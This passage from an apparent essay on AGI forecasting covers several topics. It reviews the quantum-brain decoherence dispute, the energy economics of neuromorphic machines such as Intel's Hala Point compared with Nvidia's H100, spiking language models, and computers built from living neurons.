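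The physicist Max Tegmark objected in 2000 that the brain is too warm and wet to sustain a quantum superposition for long. He calculated that collisions with surrounding molecules and the pull of nearby charges would destroy one in 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹³ seconds. Neurons take at least a thousandth of a second to do anything, which is ten billion times longer than his highest figure. Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a different kind of superposition from the one in their theory. Their corrected estimate was 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, and they suggested that ordered water and other shielding in the cell could extend it further. Their answer greatly reduces the gap, but it relies on this extra shielding, which is a conjecture.

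Later experiments have not settled the dispute. In 2020 physicists in an underground laboratory in Italy looked for the faint radiation that the simplest model of collapse through gravity predicts, and found none, but other versions don't predict that radiation. In 2024 researchers found that rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. That fits Hameroff's view that anaesthetics act on microtubules, but cells also use microtubules to transport materials, so the drug could have worked without any quantum effect.

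A more modest possibility is that neurons use superpositions that last for milliseconds, without any non-computable physics. If so, existing models of neurons leave out part of what the brain computes. Simulating that part could take an enormous amount of computation on conventional chips, and a quantum computer might do it efficiently. A forecaster who takes this possibility seriously has a reason to follow progress in quantum hardware, but brain emulation would still require the measurements it lacks today, and new ones to show which quantum states to simulate.

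## What larger neuromorphic machines would change

Neuromorphic computers save energy by skipping unnecessary work and moving data shorter distances. They don't need a problem to have a hidden mathematical pattern, which quantum computers usually need for a large speedup. How much they would help today's AI depends on how much of its work a chip can skip.

### How the chips save energy

Many neuromorphic chips use artificial neurons like those in Shiu's fly model. Each neuron adds up its incoming signals and sends a brief pulse, or spike, when the total reaches a threshold. When a spike arrives at a neuron, the chip looks up the strength of that connection and adds it to the neuron's total. A neuron that receives no spikes uses very little energy.

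The chips also store connection strengths beside the circuits that use them. Riaz explains in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power* that this reduces the energy spent on moving data.

A test by Intel shows how much the saving depends on inactive neurons. In 2024 the company announced Hala Point, a machine with 1,152 of its Loihi 2 neuromorphic chips, and reported that it performed 15 trillion operations per second per watt on a conventional type of neural network. But the engineers had removed nine in ten of the network's connections, and only 10% of its neurons were active at a time. If the 15 trillion includes the operations that the machine skipped, it actually performed about one in a hundred of them:

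15 trillion × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15 trillion operations per second per watt

Hala Point's top speed is 380 trillion synaptic operations a second, at its maximum power of 2,600 watts. That is also about 0.15 trillion operations a second per watt, so this reading is probably right.

Nvidia's H100, a graphics chip that AI companies have used since 2022, can do about 2.8 trillion operations per second per watt at the same precision, without skipping any. Each operation therefore takes about 19 times as much energy on Hala Point as on the H100, so Hala Point uses less energy overall only if it can skip about 95% of the operations.

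| Share of the operations that the network needs | Hala Point's energy use compared with the H100's |
|---|---|
| 1% | About a fifth |
| 5% | About the same |
| 10% | Twice as much |
| 100% | 19 times as much |

The comparison is rough, and it favours the H100 in one respect. A graphics chip approaches its top efficiency only when it processes many inputs together, because it can then reuse each number it fetches from memory. Hala Point doesn't need batches, so it does much better when inputs arrive one at a time and must be processed immediately, as with video from a camera.

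AI companies usually have plenty of inputs to batch, because they train models on huge collections of text and answer many users at once. Most of the work is dense arithmetic, in which nearly every number matters. Mixture-of-experts models leave much of the network idle for each piece of text, but they skip it in large blocks, which graphics chips can also do.

### What a neuron count measures

Hala Point was the largest neuromorphic machine when Intel announced it, but two larger ones followed. TU Dresden's *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (2025) describes SpiNNcloud, a machine with 35,000 SpiNNaker2 chips. *The SpiNNaker2 neuromorphic system for large-scale brain simulation and energy-efficient AI* (Vogginger, 2025) says the machine can simulate up to 5 billion neurons in real time. Zhejiang University built Darwin Monkey from 960 chips of its own design.

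| Machine | Artificial neurons | Power | Reported uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point | 1.15 billion | Up to 2,600 watts | Efficiency tests on conventional neural networks, and scientific computing research |
| SpiNNcloud | Up to 5 billion | No figure in the launch announcement | Real-time simulation of spiking networks, and research on efficient AI |
| Darwin Monkey | Over 2 billion | About 2,000 watts | A brain-inspired DeepSeek language model, and simulations of worm, zebrafish, mouse and macaque brains |

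These counts measure capacity. eeNews Europe's *World's largest neuromorphic supercomputer aims at 10bn neurons* explains that the Dresden figure comes from multiplying about five million processor cores by 1,000 neurons per core. With a more detailed neuron model that allowed only 100 per core, the same machine would hold 500 million neurons.

Intel compares Hala Point's neuron count to an owl's, and Zhejiang University says Darwin Monkey's count approaches a macaque's, although a macaque has about six billion neurons. The artificial neurons have far fewer connections than biological ones. Hala Point has room for 128 billion synapses, or about 110 per neuron, and Darwin Monkey's chips have about 40 per neuron. A human neuron has somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000.

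What a network can do depends on the strengths of its connections as well as their number. An owl-sized network with random connection strengths can't hunt mice. Nobody has the measurements needed to copy the strengths from an owl, or even from a worm with 302 neurons, so the machine's owners must find them by training the network. Intel says it didn't intend Hala Point, its neuromorphic machine, for modelling brains.

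A neuromorphic machine on the scale of the human brain is already feasible. Storing 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would take roughly 800 to 8,000 Hala Point systems, which would use 2 to 20 megawatts, far less than the largest AI data centres use. But there is no human brain data to load into such a machine, and no training method that would make it intelligent.

Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, expected systems with more than 10 billion neurons by 2026. Silicon Saxony's *SpiNNcloud Expands in Germany with Leipzig University AI and HPC System* (2025) describes a commercial design that can hold 10.5 billion neurons. The version Leipzig University ordered has about 650,000 cores, enough for 650 million neurons at 1,000 per core.

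### McCarthy's objection to special machines

McCarthy observed that many researchers had invented new kinds of machine, hoping they would be intelligent in ways computers could not be. The inventors usually simulated their machines on a computer first, then came to doubt that they were worth building. A computer can simulate any other kind of machine, and companies had spent many billions of dollars making computers faster, so a new machine would have to be very fast to beat a computer simulating it.

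SpiNNaker2 illustrates his point, because its cores are ordinary low-power processors running programs that simulate neurons. Any other computer with enough memory could run the same simulation, but more slowly or with more energy. Some neuromorphic chips use analogue circuits. A digital computer can't reproduce their noise exactly, but it can add random noise of the same kind. Neuromorphic hardware therefore changes how much time and energy a computation takes, but not which computations are possible.

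Whether such a machine is worth building depends on how quickly ordinary chips improve. Hooker (2020) estimates in *The Hardware Lottery* that developing a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years. If ordinary chips double in performance every two years, a tenfold lead lasts less than seven years, and development could use up almost half of that time. The case against building one was therefore stronger when ordinary chips were improving quickly. If Dettmers is right that they have nearly stopped improving, a tenfold lead could last much longer.

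### What the measured savings are worth

The largest reported gains come from narrow tasks. Intel says Loihi systems can use 100 times less energy than conventional processors and graphics chips when they solve optimisation problems or run trained neural networks. For the neural networks, its evidence comes from small tasks such as processing video and sound.

*Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (Chik, 2026) compares Nvidia's A100, a graphics chip from 2020, with a Peking University chip that stores and processes data in the same place. The task was reconstructing the folded surface of the brain, according to Xinhua's *首款神经动力学芯片问世 有助于脑机接口等技术发展* (2026), which also reports a lead of only 4 to 36 times over specialised accelerators. Much of the advantage over the graphics chip may therefore come from specialisation.

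Greatly reducing calculations doesn't guarantee a similar gain in speed either. Live Science's *New AI chip mimics the human brain's capacity for split-second motor control* describes a chip that responds only to unexpected events and needs 10,000 times fewer calculations. In simulated tests, it detected irregular heartbeats with 98% accuracy, but only twice as fast as conventional AI systems. SpiNNcloud's manufacturer advertises 18 times the energy efficiency of current graphics chips, but doesn't specify a task.

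The energy savings on language models vary with the comparison. In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a model with 370 million parameters to Loihi 2. In preliminary tests it used half as much energy as conventional language models on a small graphics chip and produced text up to three times as fast. IBM reported a larger gain in 2024 with NorthPole, a chip that keeps its memory beside its processors but doesn't use spiking neurons. Running a three-billion-parameter model, it produced about 73 times as many tokens per unit of energy as the graphics chip that responded fastest among those tested. Graphics chips are more efficient when users can wait a little longer, because they can then process more requests together.

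Keeping all the memory on the chip also takes many chips. IBM used 16 for its small model. At one byte per connection, Hala Point's 1,152 Loihi 2 chips hold 128 gigabytes, less than half the memory of a single high-end AI chip. A model with a trillion parameters would fill about 9,000 Loihi 2 chips or four of the AI chips.

Suppose engineers overcame this and built a chip that did all of AI's computation with a tenth of the energy, at the same price and speed as existing chips. The effect on a timeline would depend on whether money or electricity limited AI development. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that energy made up 2–6% of the cost of developing leading models. At 5%, the chip would reduce the total cost by 4.5%, and AGI would arrive about eight days sooner by the substitution model's formula. If companies had enough money but couldn't get more electricity, the chip would let them do ten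 times as much computation with the power they had, and AGI would arrive about 14 months sooner.

A chip that could run models but not train them would save less. If a company with a fixed supply of electricity used half for training and half for running models, switching to the new chip for running models would free enough power to nearly double its training compute, saving about four months. These are substantial gains for a company short of power, but no one has yet shown a tenfold saving from a neuromorphic chip on the work of a large AI data centre.

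### Whether different machines would lead to a different design

By Hooker's argument, neuromorphic machines could play a larger role. An idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks lost this lottery for decades, until researchers began running them on graphics chips. Most of the specialized AI computers of the 1980s and early 1990s didn't help, because their designers built them for programs that reasoned with logical rules.

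Today's AI chips may be holding back other approaches to AI. Hooker's example is capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to help vision systems recognise rotated objects and keep track of how their parts fit together. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics chips and other AI accelerators, which are best at multiplying large blocks of numbers. A chip pays for itself only if people use it for more than three years, so designers build for methods that are already popular. This makes those methods cheaper to run and the alternatives look worse.

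The missing part of an AGI design could be in a similar position. Brains seem to learn through local changes at each synapse, without sending errors back through the whole network as backpropagation does. They also keep learning throughout life, whereas neural networks often lose old skills when trained on new data. Intel hopes that research on Hala Point will lead to language models that learn continuously, one of the abilities Hassabis considers missing. If continuous learning requires a kind of network that runs badly on graphics chips, a large neuromorphic machine could bring the design date forward.

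However, researchers can already study spiking networks on ordinary chips, using free software such as snnTorch, Norse and NEST. If a spiking network runs 100 times less efficiently on graphics chips than it would on suitable hardware, researchers whose compute grows 2.5-fold a year can make up the difference in about five years. With the same disadvantage, a developer using 10²⁵ FLOP could give a spiking network the equivalent of 10²³ FLOP of training. AlexNet needed less than a hundred-thousandth of that, so a shortage of suitable hardware no longer explains why no spiking network has had comparable success.

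Spiking has also been tried in large language models. In 2025 a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences used conventional graphics chips to build SpikingBrain, in versions with 7 and 76 billion parameters. The models performed about as well as comparable open models and handled very long texts much faster, but they showed no new kind of ability. About 69% of their signals were zero, well short of the 95% at which Hala Point would match an H100. The test doesn't rule out a better brain-like design, because the team started from an existing language model and kept much of its structure. Few developers have spent heavily on designs that depart further from existing models, and some ideas look bad until someone tries them at large scale.

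Neuromorphic researchers' own writing suggests that the field lacks more than large machines. Kudithipudi and colleagues write that programmers often have to work close to the circuit level, and that a program for one chip may not run on another. Researchers haven't agreed on benchmarks, so they can't easily tell which approach is better. They also have no proof, comparable to Shor's algorithm in quantum computing, that their machines have an advantage on an important problem.

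Training is difficult too, because a neuron either spikes or doesn't. A slight change to a connection usually leaves the output unchanged, so backpropagation can't determine which way to adjust the connection. Researchers get around this by replacing the sudden threshold with a smooth curve when they calculate the adjustments. They usually do this training on graphics chips. Kudithipudi and colleagues list lifelong learning from local changes as an open question, and they ask whether neurons and synapses are the right units to build with.

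They still hope for an "AlexNet moment" and think it could come from a small machine, since AlexNet needed only two graphics cards. If so, a forecaster should give more weight to a small neuromorphic system that learns something conventional networks can't than to a system with a record number of neurons.

### Computers made of living neurons

Some companies use real neurons instead of imitating them. Cortical Labs, an Australian start-up, makes computers that contain human neurons. Technicians grow the neurons from stem cells on a chip covered in electrodes, which stimulate the cells and record their responses. In August, NUS Medicine (2026), part of the National University of Singapore, showed a rack of 20 of these computers with Cortical Labs and the data centre operator DayOne. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) puts the total at 16 million neurons,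 about as many as a frog has. The cells last about six months.

The partners promote the rack as a way to expand AI with less electricity, but Stan notes in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (2026) that their announcement contains no energy figures. Cortical Labs says elsewhere that a full rack uses 800 to 1,000 watts. That is at least 50 microwatts per neuron, more than 20 times as much as Hala Point uses. A living neuron may do far more than an artificial one, but nobody has published benchmarks showing how much useful work the rack does.

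Laboratory results are also modest. Qazinform's *Princeton researchers merge living neurons with electronics to build bio-hybrid chip* reports that a device with about 70,000 neurons helped a trained algorithm distinguish simple patterns of electrical pulses. Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) says the technology is years or decades away from challenging mainstream computing.

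McCarthy's objection only partly applies to living neurons. A computer could simulate them in principle, but nobody has the measurements to do it accurately, and a living culture works without those measurements. Its owners still have to find a way to train it, and they can't copy what it has learned into a new culture when the cells die.
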